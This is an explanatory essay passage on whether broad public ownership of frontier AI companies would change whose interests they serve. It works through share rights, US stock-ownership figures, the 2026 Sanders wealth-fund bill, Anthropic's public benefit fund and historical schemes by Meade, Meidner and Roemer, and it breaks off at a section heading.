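# Would broad public ownership of frontier AI firms change whose interests they serve?

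## What a share gives its owner, and the argument for public ownership

Public ownership of frontier AI firms means that citizens at large, and not only founders, employees and private investors, would hold shares in the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026, US senators, the president and some of the companies proposed versions of this idea. Supporters hope it would divide the money from AI more fairly and also change how the firms behave. Shareholders get part of what a company earns more or less automatically, but whether their ownership changes what the company does depends on the powers that come with a share, who holds shares now, and several steps between a shareholder's vote and a model's answer.

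### What a share is

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a cash-flow right, which is a claim on the company's dividends and value, and a control right, which is the power to elect directors and to vote on or veto major decisions such as a merger. A company can sell either right without the other, though most people think of them as one thing.

Kestle Ferries, an invented example, runs two boats between a port and a small island. It has 1,000 shares. Ruth, the founder, owns 300, an investor on the mainland owns 300, and 400 island households own one each. Last year the company had $100,000 left after paying its crew, its fuel bill, its lenders and its taxes. Shareholders come after all of these, which is why their income varies so much. The company kept $60,000 towards a new engine and paid out $40,000, or $40 a share. Ruth and the investor got $12,000 each, and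 every island household got $40. If a boat sinks and the company owes more than it has, the shareholders lose what they put in but usually nothing more. This limit matters for companies whose products could do damage on a large scale, because the damage could far exceed what the owners stand to lose.

Shareholders do not run the company themselves. They elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the broad plan and decides how much profit to pay out. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register, directors owe a duty of care (to inform themselves and decide carefully) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests ahead of their own). They owe these duties to the company and its shareholders as a body, not just to the shareholders who voted for them. In an ordinary company, they do not owe them to customers, neighbours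 or the public. Courts rarely second-guess a board that informed itself and had no conflict of interest, so directors have wide discretion. They can raise wages or pay for a local school's roof, so long as they can give a reason why the company gains in the end.

Suppose the islanders want a winter service that would lose $30,000 a year, or $30 a share. An island household would give up $30 for a boat in January, while the investor would give up $9,000 and get nothing. The company has three directors, and under the usual rule each share carries one vote for each seat, so Ruth and the investor, with 600 votes to the islanders' 400, can fill all three. The islanders get 40% of the dividends but may have no seat on the board. Even sympathetic directors could not run the winter boat purely for the islanders' benefit. They would need a business case, perhaps that people who cannot get off the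 island in January move away and stop buying tickets in July.

A company can widen the gap between money and votes by issuing share classes, which are kinds of stock with different votes or different claims on profit. If Kestle turned Ruth's 300 shares into a class with ten votes each, she would cast 3,000 of 3,700 votes, or 81%, and still collect 30% of the dividends. The islanders would keep their 40% of the dividends but have 11% of the votes. Kestle could also issue shares with no votes, or give the island council a single special share that pays nothing but lets the council veto a sale of the boats. So if we know only that the public owns 40% of a company, we know its share of the dividends but almost nothing about its power.

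### One person, several interests

An islander is both an owner of the ferry and a passenger on it. A person can have more roles than that with an AI firm. A freelance translator, for example, might have $20,000 in a retirement fund, $1,000 of it in one AI firm's shares. As an owner, she gains when the firm's value rises. She is also a worker, because the firm pays her by the hour in the evenings to grade its model's answers, and her wage is a cost to the owners. As a customer, she drafts her invoices with the model and wants it to be cheap, reliable and honest with her. Her translation business also competes with the model. As a taxpayer, she benefits from the tax the firm pays and helps pay for any subsidy it receives. As a resident, she is exposed to its risks. A criminal might use the model to break into her hospital's computers, for example, even if she had never bought anything from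 the firm. Economists call harm that a company's activity does to people who are not party to it an external harm.

A shareholder's interest in a firm's share price can be much smaller than her interest in her income from work. If a translator owns $1,000 of shares in an AI firm and they rise by a fifth because its translation product sells well, she gains $200. If the same product takes a tenth of her $50,000 income, she loses $5,000 a year and is worse off overall. A household with $5 million in the same shares and no income from translation gains $1 million.

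### Who owns American companies now

Share ownership is already common in the United States. The Federal Reserve surveys family finances every three years and published its latest results in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that, according to this survey, 56% of families owned stock in some form in 2025, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% held shares in their own name. The median holding among these direct holders was $30,000, but a small number of very large portfolios raised the mean to $524,300.

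Stock ownership looks much less equal when measured by dollars than by the number of families who own shares. The Federal Reserve also publishes quarterly estimates of how wealth is divided between rich and poor households, which combine the survey with totals for the whole economy. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of the company shares and mutual funds that households own outside pensions, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). (A mutual fund pools many savers' money and invests it in many companies.) The top 10% held 88% and the bottom half 0.6%, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026), which uses the same data. Stock is distributed far more unequally than wealth in general, of which the top 1% held 32.5% that quarter, by the figures in *The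 Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all household wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds outside pensions | Average holding of these per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% | about $24 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% | about $2 million |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.4% | about $137,000 |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.6% | about $6,000 |

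The averages in the last column assume about 135 million households. That total follows from ICI's *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025), a survey by the fund industry's trade body, which found that 76.0 million households, or 56.4%, owned funds of some kind. An equal split of the whole $65 trillion would give each household about $480,000.

The smallest number is uncertain. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the quarterly figures after the latest survey are forecasts, and that estimates change when new data arrive. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series put the bottom half at 1.1% for the first quarter, nearly double the figure for the second quarter. Poorer households probably did not sell half their stock in three months, so "about 1% or less" is the safe reading.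 The figures also cover only American households, and foreign investors own a good deal of American stock.

The inequality is old. In the Federal Reserve series, the top 1%'s share was 42.7% in 1989, 39.3% in 2001 and 52.4% in 2019. It rose overall even though saving for retirement through the stock market became common over those decades.

Pensions and index funds spread stock ownership more widely, though less than one might expect. An index fund buys every company on a published list, such as the 500 large firms of the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to their size, so a saver with such a fund owns a small part of Google's parent company and of Meta without having chosen to. A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange stays out of these funds until it lists. Many Americans hold their funds in a defined-contribution plan such as a 401(k), a retirement account whose value rises and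 falls with its investments. These accounts are much more evenly spread than other stock. The top 1% had about 11.8% of the money in them in early 2026, according to the sum of two Federal Reserve series, one for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles and one for the top 0.1%. But in Liverance's publication, which used the 2025 survey and included retirement accounts along with everything else, the top 10% still had about 82% of the stock.

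A traditional (defined-benefit) pension works differently. The employer promises a fixed income in retirement, and a pension fund owns shares to pay it. The top 1% hold only about 6.6% of these promises, again based on two Federal Reserve series (one for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles, one for the top 0.1%). But the retired teacher at the end of the chain does not quite own the shares. If they double in value, her pension mostly stays the same. The employer, or the taxpayer behind a public employer, takes the gains and makes up the losses.

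In both kinds of plan, and in index funds generally, the fund is the shareholder, so its managers or trustees usually vote instead of the saver. Tens of millions of Americans therefore have a cash-flow right, mostly a small one, in the companies that build AI, but no control right they can use themselves.

Household stock holdings, including those in retirement accounts, rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). Liverance puts the rise at 45% of Americans' annual after-tax income. If the gain was spread in proportion to existing holdings, the top tenth of households received about $8.8 trillion of it. Peck and Phillips describe stock investors as the only group that benefits wholly from AI, while most Americans are anxious about it.

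### The argument

A non-voting stake that paid every citizen the same dividend would change who gets this money, and someone who wants only that can stop there. The claim that public ownership would change what the firms do needs more. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Citizens as owners would want something different from what the present owners want.
2. Their stake would carry control, and not only a claim on profit.
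3. Whoever votes the shares would act on what citizens want.
4. The company's goals would reach its models, so that a change in what the owners want would change how the models behave.

Therefore broad public ownership would change whose interests the firms, and the AI they build, serve.

The household figures are the best reason to believe that citizens would want something different from what present owners want. Most shares, by value, now belong to households for whom a frontier firm is mainly an investment. If the shares were spread evenly, the typical owner would be more like the translator, with more at stake as a worker or a resident than as a shareholder. Like the island household, she might give up some dividend for something she values more. But wealthy shareholders also live in the world that AI changes, and a catastrophe would harm them too. And citizens who come to rely on a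 yearly cheque may want a bigger one, just as other investors do.

Control depends on how many votes an owner has and what rights are written into the shares. Kestle's islanders had 40% of the shares and could not fill one board seat, even before Ruth got her ten votes a share. A public stake of 5% or 10% in a firm with a dominant founder could leave every decision unchanged. But the island council's single share, with its veto, would do more to keep the boats on the island than all 400 of the islanders' ordinary shares.

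Even if publicly owned shares carried votes, someone would have to cast them on behalf of 200 million or more adults, who cannot meet to discuss a company's plans for its next model. The job would fall to a fund manager, a government appointee, a charity's trustees or some new body, each with their own career, employer or party to consider. Existing funds already separate the person whose savings are at stake from the person who votes, and a public fund could do the same.

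The fourth premise matters only for part of the conclusion. Owners who controlled a firm could change its prices, lobbying, spending on safety research or release dates without changing how its models respond to anyone. To change the models, the owners' wishes would have to pass from the board to the executives and then to the staff who write the alignment target, the standards of behaviour that the developer trains the model to meet. Training would then have to produce a model that meets those standards. The owners' wishes could be lost at any of these steps. The path is still shorter than in most industries, because a few people can write down in one document how a product with very many users should behave.

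Even if every premise of the argument holds, a company's legal purpose might change whose interests it serves without any change of owner. If Kestle's founding document obliged its directors to weigh year-round access to the island alongside profit, they would have to consider the winter boat even if the mainland investor owned every share. Some AI firms already have a legal form that sets a public purpose beside profit, so the case for public ownership depends on it adding something to what such a purpose achieves alone.

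Public ownership might instead change the owners' interests more than it changes the firms. Suppose a public stake pays every adult $1,000 a year, and the legislature is considering a safety rule that would cut the payment to $800. Voters who would have supported the rule if they owned no stake would now lose $200 a year under it, and the government that enforces the rule may also manage the shares that lose value.

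## The ways the public could be given a stake

People who agree that the public should own part of the AI industry can still disagree about who holds the shares, who votes them and who gets the money. The shares could be held by the Treasury, a charity, a subsidiary of the company itself or citizens in their own accounts, and the effect of a 5% stake would depend on who held it.

### Half of every large AI company

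Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, made the largest proposal of 2026. In his New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI firms built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying, so the wealth should go to everyone. He wanted the public to have power over the firms as well as money from them, and in June he introduced a bill to provide both.

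The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock. A company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own 50% of the total after the tax. Kestle Ferries, with its 1,000 shares, would therefore issue another 1,000. Issuing only 500 would give the public a third of the company. Ruth and the mainland investor would each go from 30% to 15%, and the islanders from 40% to 20%, though they would all keep every share they started with. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so a company could not pay the tax in non-voting stock alone.

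Companies would owe the public fund more shares after the initial tax, although the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the tax one-time in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Whenever a company issued shares, whether to raise money or to pay its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. To give an engineer 100 new shares, Kestle would have to create 200. This rule would keep the public's stake at half as the company grew. A company that underpaid would face a penalty based on a rate of 60%.

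The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The definition of AI covers models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023), data centres, the chips and networking equipment inside them, and advanced robots. The tax would therefore apply to all five of the frontier AI firms named earlier, to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and to a manufacturer of warehouse robots that has never trained a language model.

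Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a half stake in Google's parent company would mainly be a stake in an advertising business. The bill would make each covered company split its AI business from everything else within 90 days. According to the sponsors' summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, this is meant to give the public a stake in the AI business only. But the bill's wording seems to go further, because it would bar any entity engaged in any other business from holding the separated AI company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Both do a great deal besides AI, so on a literal reading they would have to give up those stakes. Ninety days is also very short. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself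 up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven members with the Senate's consent, four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party.

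The commission would have to pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. High returns are not among them, and a company can stay solvent without earning its owners much. The fund's representatives on each board could pursue these goals even against the financial interests of the other shareholders, which the directors of an ordinary company are not allowed to do. It is uncertain whether seven political appointees would pursue the goals faithfully.

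Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to everyone in the country or on things like health care, education and housing. The bill only authorises this spending, so Congress would have to pass another law to release the money. It could choose to fund health care, for example, and make no payments to the public.

As far as the public record shows, the bill has not moved since the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's legislative database entry, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists it as S.4825, which went to committee on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, though the general idea has supporters in the industry. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027,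 Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### What the payments would come to

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised more than $1,000 a person to start with. Paying out 5 per cent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, which matches the promise.

If a 50% stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give $35 billion, or about $100 a person. A family of four would get about $400 a year, compared with $4,100 from the 50% stake.

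| Public stake | Value | 5% payout a year | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
| 50% of Anthropic alone | about $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
| Anthropic's own 5% fund | about $70 billion | $3.5 billion | about $10 |

The rows for Anthropic are approximate because they combine the $83 price at which it sold shares in November 2026 with its share count from June. They also show that much of the $1,000 depends on the bill covering many companies. Half of a single frontier AI firm, even one worth $1.4 trillion, would give each person about $100 a year.

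A bigger problem is where the cash would come from. A fund that owns shares gets cash when companies pay dividends or when it sells shares. Under the bill, no payout could force the fund to sell. To provide the $350 billion through dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the owners of the other half of the shares would get the same amount per share. Some companies could not come close to paying that much. Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026). The commission could sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, the public's stake and voting power would fall from half to about 30% in ten years.

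The payments would also vary a lot from year to year. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, is the model Sanders cites most, and its dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's legislature chooses the amount, but the state at least bases its withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years. The Sanders bill would use a one-year average, and its fund would own only one kind of company. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed down, the payment would fall to about $500 within a year or so.

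### What the companies and the president have proposed

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas OpenAI published in April 2026, includes a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people with no money in the financial markets. The proposal is about who gets paid, and either a fund made up of ordinary index funds or one with a large block of votes in OpenAI would fit its description.

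Sanders's bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, as industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. But Musk proposed that the federal government send people cheques, which it can do without owning any shares. Anthropic's position is closer to the bill's description. It said a sovereign wealth fund would help "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed handing over half its stock, which is what Sanders wants. Press reports put the size of a voluntary donation at 5%.

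President Trump has also spoken in favour of a public share in the AI industry. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund. That August the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants that Intel had already won. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A government that wanted 5% of an AI firm could sign the same kind of agreement, which would give the public a financial stake but little independent voting power.

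Only one of the 2026 proposals has led to a transfer of shares in a frontier AI firm. In October, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The company said the fund might make large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. It promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

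The fund now has 846,840,960 shares, according to 日本時事新聞, which read the final prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. At the $83 offer price, they were worth about $70.3 billion. Because Anthropic owns the fund outright, it has in effect set aside some of its own shares. Its other shareholders give up nothing for good until the fund sells shares or gives them away. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading by a small website that discloses its use of Anthropic's Claude model, points out that Anthropic's accounts do not count the shares as outstanding while the fund holds them.

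The fund's shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. They are Class N shares, which mostly go to Anthropic's business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed before the listing. Class N shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. If the fund gave its shares to a million laid-off workers, those workers would probably get votes, but the public would together have 49.9% of the general vote and the founders would have 50.1%.

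For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Once the board approves rules for the fund, four managers will decide how to spend the public's 5%: Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company; their co-founder Jack Clark; and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the oversight trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Citizens neither own these shares nor choose the people who control them, though the managers may spend the money very well.

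Each time Anthropic's share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, the board may add up to 2% more to the fund's stake, but does not have to. The first milestone is $124.50, one and a half times the offer price, and the next two are about $187 and $280. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so the first increase cannot come before spring 2027. Token Runner calculates that three increases would bring the fund's stake to roughly 11%.

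In October, Anthropic announced that the 5% transfer was "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, it described the shares as already transferred in its registration document, where Token Runner found no mention of a vote. The final prospectus in November also treated the transfer as complete. Shareholders of private Delaware companies can consent in writing without a meeting. Anthropic's may have done this, but that is an inference from the transfer having gone through.

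Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Most of that comes from the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares and from a programme that matches employees' donations. 日本時事新聞, citing the prospectus, reports that the founders can withdraw their pledges. The founders and employees will also choose which causes receive these shares, so this is better described as philanthropy than as public ownership.

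OpenAI has no equivalent fund, though its founding charity, the OpenAI Foundation, already holds a large stake in the company. In October 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) still described both companies as sketching plans.

### Older designs

A non-voting public stake in AI firms with a yearly payment to citizens would be very close to a plan by James Meade, a British economist who won the Nobel prize in 1977. Meade wanted the state to own a large part of the country's company shares without running the companies. British governments after 1945 had done the opposite with coal and the railways. They took over the management and compensated the old owners with government bonds, so much of the income went out again as interest. In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade called his reversal "topsy-turvy nationalisation". The state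 would own shares through investment funds with their own managers and use the income to pay every citizen an equal "social dividend". He wanted citizens to have a secure income and companies to keep competing for profit.

Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's main trade union confederation, wanted control as well. In the mid-1970s he proposed that large companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds that the unions would run. A company that earned 10% a year on the value of its shares would issue new shares worth 2% of its value each year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. They would reach half sooner in more profitable companies. The Sanders bill would also force companies to issue new shares, but all at once instead of over decades.

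Swedish businesses fought the plan for worker ownership, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December. Five regional funds bought shares on the open market with money from a profits tax and a payroll levy, and no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in any listed company. A new conservative-led government abolished the funds in the early 1990s and put much of the money into research foundations. By then the funds still owned only a small part of the stock market, and they never had enough votes to test whether worker ownership would have changed how Swedish companies behaved. Their abolition shows that a later government can undo a public stake within a decade.

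In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the American economist John Roemer proposed a second currency, the coupon, to prevent the rich from buying everyone else's shares. Every citizen would get an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood and could use them to buy shares in mutual funds, which would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. Nobody could sell coupons or shares for money. Citizens could switch funds and would receive the dividends, and at death their shares would go back to the state. Share prices in coupons would still rise and fall, so they would indicate which companies were doing well. Roemer also expected small, equal owners to tolerate less of what he called "public bads", such as pollution.

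### When people can sell

Roemer's ban on selling seems less harsh in light of what happened in Czechoslovakia and Russia, which gave shares to the whole population in the early 1990s and let people sell them. In Czechoslovakia, an adult could buy a book of voucher points for about a week's wages and bid them for shares in state companies. More than eight million people took part in the first round, but most left the choice of companies to investment funds, which collected about 70% of the points. The funds attracted so many partly because Viktor Kožený, founder of the Harvard funds (unrelated to the university), promised people ten times their money after a year. Managers of some funds then moved the assets into their own companies, a practice Czechs named "tunnelling".

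Russia issued about 148 million vouchers starting in October 1992, one per person, and people could sell them for cash at once. Many did, in a year when prices rose more than twentyfold. At their peak price of around $20, all the vouchers together were worth about $3 billion. Most companies also chose a scheme that let managers and workers buy 51% of the shares cheaply, and many workers later sold theirs to the managers. Ownership became highly concentrated within a few years.

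Letting people sell their shares did not cause all of these problems. The Russian state lost several of its biggest oil and metals companies through rigged auctions in 1995, when bankers lent it money and took shares as security. The Czech losses were largely the fault of unsupervised managers, a problem that could also arise in a fund whose members cannot sell. American courts and stock markets also work far better than those countries' did then, so an American selling a free AI share could easily check its price and would get a fair one.

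But a fair price would not keep ownership broad. A household with $400 in the bank and $2,000 in free AI shares may sensibly sell them, especially if its car breaks down. The buyer is likely to have spare money, and so to be near the top of the distribution described earlier. Requiring people to keep their shares for five years would only delay such sales. Any design that depends on citizens staying owners has to restrict sales, as Roemer's does, or keep the shares in a fund and give people only the income, as Alaska does.

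| Design | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders bill (2026) | Federal fund, 50% of each large AI company | Seven commissioners | Everyone, or public services, as Congress decides |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (2026) | A national fund | Open | Every citizen |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (2026) | The company's own subsidiary | Nobody | Whoever the board, and later four managers, choose |
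| US stake in Intel (2025) | Federal government, about 10% | The government, but mostly with Intel's board | The Treasury |
| Meade's social dividend | The state, through investment funds | Fund managers | Every citizen, equally |
| Meidner's wage-earner funds | Union funds | Union representatives | Workers as a group |
| Roemer's coupons | Citizens, through mutual funds, with no sales for money | Mostly fund managers | Every adult |
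| Czech and Russian vouchers | Citizens at first, then whoever bought | Whoever bought | Whoever bought |

None of the 2026 proposals gives individual citizens a vote. Only Sanders's bill would use the public's shares to change what AI firms do, and seven commissioners would vote those shares. Anthropic's fund is the only one that holds any shares, and they are non-voting.

### Objections to taking the shares

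Most of the criticism is about the Sanders bill, because a company that gives its shares away voluntarily has little reason to object. The simplest objection is that taking half a company without paying for it is seizure. Sanders answers that the AI firms took from the public first, by training on people's work without permission. Someone who accepts that argument for OpenAI could still reject it for a company that makes network switches or warehouse robots. The bill needs a second argument for those companies, perhaps that they have also profited from the AI boom, but then it is hard to see why the bill should be limited to AI.

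The loss would fall mainly on the wealthy, because they own most of the stock. A household with $5 million in an AI firm's shares would lose about $2.5 million. The translator would lose $500 of her $1,000. If half of her $20,000 retirement fund were in covered companies, she would lose $5,000, and the yearly payment would make that up in five years. Traditional pension funds would also lose money, and employers and taxpayers would bear that loss.

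The bill might also be unconstitutional. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Congress can tax without compensating anyone, so much depends on whether a court would see the bill as a tax. Even then, the Constitution requires any "direct" tax other than an income tax to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The drafters call theirs an excise tax on AI activity, and the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation in 1911. But that tax was 1% of income, while this one would take half the company in stock, along with board seats. The Court avoided ruling on taxes on what people own in *Moore v. United States* (2024). I do not expect the bill to survive in its present form, but no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

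Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill guards against this by treating a foreign company that takes over an American AI company as American if the old shareholders own most of it, or if its managers stay in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Moving the headquarters on paper would therefore not avoid the bill. But the rule does not stop a founder from starting in London or Toronto, and the threshold of $200 million in AI sales gives her a reason to. If a company worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI sales signed one more contract for $2 million, its owners would lose half of it. A tax that began at a few per cent and rose with size would avoid this cliff, but the bill does not include one.

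American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* argues that putting the federal government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive people of new products. It probably would slow some things down. Sanders said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, so he and the think tank largely agree about the effect and disagree about whether it is bad. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would create a new regulatory regime as well as a payment. That is accurate, and the regulatory regime is why the bill would affect how AI firms behave, while a plain tax would not.

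The last worry is that AI shares may be far too expensive now, so a government that bought them with borrowed money could lose a lot. That is a good reason not to buy shares, but the Sanders bill would not have the government buy any. The fund would still own half the shares and bear half of any fall in the companies' value, so Sanders's office was wrong to claim that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. If Congress had promised people housing or health care out of a $7 trillion fund and the fund fell to $3 trillion, Congress would have to find the missing $200 billion a year somewhere else or break the promise.

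## Whether citizens would want something different from other owners

In a 1993 paper, *Would Economic Democracy Decrease the Amount of Public Bads?*, John Roemer argued that small, equal owners would tolerate less pollution. A public bad is a harm that everyone in a place suffers. Roemer had in mind harms that also raise profits, and much of what people fear from AI firms fits that description.

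### Why small owners want less harm

Let x measure how far a firm goes with something that makes money and does harm. P(x) is the firm's profit, which rises with x but more and more slowly. Each person suffers a harm d(x), counted in dollars, which rises faster and faster. Someone who owns a share s of the firm ends up with s·P(x) − d(x), and she does best where

s·P′(x) = d′(x).

At that point, one more step would add as much to her harm as to her part of the profit. A larger s increases her part of the profit from that step, so she would want to go further. The exact rate is dx/ds = P′(x) / (d″(x) − s·P″(x)), which is positive because d″ is positive and P″ is negative.

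Suppose a firm worth $1.4 trillion is deciding how many weeks of safety testing to skip before it releases a model. Skipping initially earns $10 billion a week, and that rate falls by $1 billion for each week skipped, reaching zero at ten weeks. The harm to each of 340 million people grows at $10 a week once the firm has skipped one week, $20 a week after two, and so on. All the numbers are invented.

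| What the person owns | Value of her shares | Weeks of testing she would skip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | 0 |
| An equal part of a 5% public stake | about $200 | 0.1 |
| An equal part of a 50% public stake | about $2,100 | 1.3 |
| An equal part of the whole firm | about $4,100 | 2.3 |
| A large retirement account, all in this firm | $50,000 | 7.8 |
| A rich household's holding | $5 million | 9.97 |

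Everyone in the table dislikes the harm equally and differs only in their share. The best choice for all 340 million people together, counting all the profit and harm, is 2.3 weeks. Citizens who own half the firm would stop too early, because the other half of the profit goes to someone else. But their choice is only about $2 billion worse than the best one, while the rich household's is about $130 billion worse.

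The table also shows that owning a stake makes citizens less strict, and a later section covers how this affects them as voters. The case for public ownership therefore has to be that citizens already care about harm and that a stake gives them a vote they lack now, rather than that owning shares makes them care.

In Roemer's own model, everybody voted on the level of pollution, rather than owners setting it in the boardroom, and the rich could have extra influence in the election. He calculated the outcomes for two economies that were identical except that people in one of them could sell their shares for goods. There, the poor and the middle class sold many of their shares to the rich, who then pushed for more pollution. When the rich had about a quarter of the political influence, pollution was 50% higher than in the economy where nobody could sell.

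His result therefore holds only if no large owners remain, and the Sanders bill would leave many. The household with $5 million in the firm would have its share halved and would then want to skip 9.94 weeks of testing instead of 9.97. Half the votes might go to people who want something different, but the rich would have nearly as much reason to lobby as before.

### When the result fails

Roemer's 1994 book has a fuller version of the formula, in which harm raises wages as well as profits. Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, accepted the algebra but thought the economic model too simple. He let people choose how many hours to work and gave them the kind of preferences economists usually assume, in which richer people will pay more for clean air. In the simplest version, the Cobb-Douglas form, Roemer's result disappears. A household's share of the capital has no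 effect on how much pollution it wants, because an extra unit of pollution raises everyone's income by the same percentage, and everyone would give up the same percentage to avoid it.

In a more general version, the answer depends on how easily a firm can pollute more instead of hiring workers. Yunker calculated how much pollution two households would want when one owned 90% of the capital and the other 10%. If substitution was easy (an elasticity of 1.25), the rich household wanted 28% more pollution than the poor one, because extra pollution then shifts income from wages to profits and owners gain most from it. If substitution was hard (0.75), the rich household wanted 21% less, because workers then gain most.

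Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI firms. But when the harm is lost work, as when a translator's clients switch to a model, the profit comes partly out of wages, which looks more like the case in which Roemer is right. The opposite could be true of a data centre that pollutes a town but employs half its residents. Yunker also cites some evidence from outside the models, a study of California ballot measures in which richer districts opposed environmental initiatives more than poorer districts did.

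The result is weakest for catastrophes. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the $5 million household could die in it like anybody else, and might pay more than the translator to lower the risk. Citizens and billionaires could still disagree about how likely this is without having conflicting interests. Very large investors have a further reason to worry about harm because they also own other companies that would suffer from it, as the next section discusses.

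Some people would also gain as customers from an earlier release. A student who would get a free tutor two months sooner may want less testing than the firm does, even if she owns no shares.

### One hundred billion dollars, put to a vote

Suppose a yes-or-no decision would add $100 billion to the profits of the AI firms and cost each of 340 million people $400. The total harm, $136 billion, would exceed the gain. If the public owns half the firms, each citizen's share of the profit is $50 billion divided by 340 million, or about $147, so she loses $253 and votes no. An investor who owns 1% of the firms gains $1 billion, loses $400 and votes yes. Citizens would vote no even if the public owned the firms outright, because each citizen's share of the profit would be about $294.

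This is the best case for the first premise. It depends on the harm being spread evenly.

If the same $136 billion loss fell on a tenth of the people, each of those 34 million would lose $4,000. They might be translators, or people who live near a power plant that stays open to supply a data centre. The other 306 million would gain $147 each and lose nothing, so if people voted their own interests, nine out of ten would vote yes. The majority of small owners would then agree with the billionaire. Even if the public gave its whole $50 billion gain to the people harmed, they would get about $1,470 each, a little over a third of what they lost.

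A public stake therefore protects people from harms that most of the public shares. It does little about harms to a minority, whose members are outvoted as owners just as they can be as citizens. They might be worse off than before, since other citizens would have $147 to lose by siding with them.

Foreigners would have no vote. If the $136 billion fell entirely on people in other countries, every American would gain $147 and no voter would lose money. For example, a developer can save money by checking its model's safeguards thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Swahili, and most victims of the resulting scams would live outside the United States. An American public fund would make the firms' owners more representative of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

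### Profit or the owners' welfare

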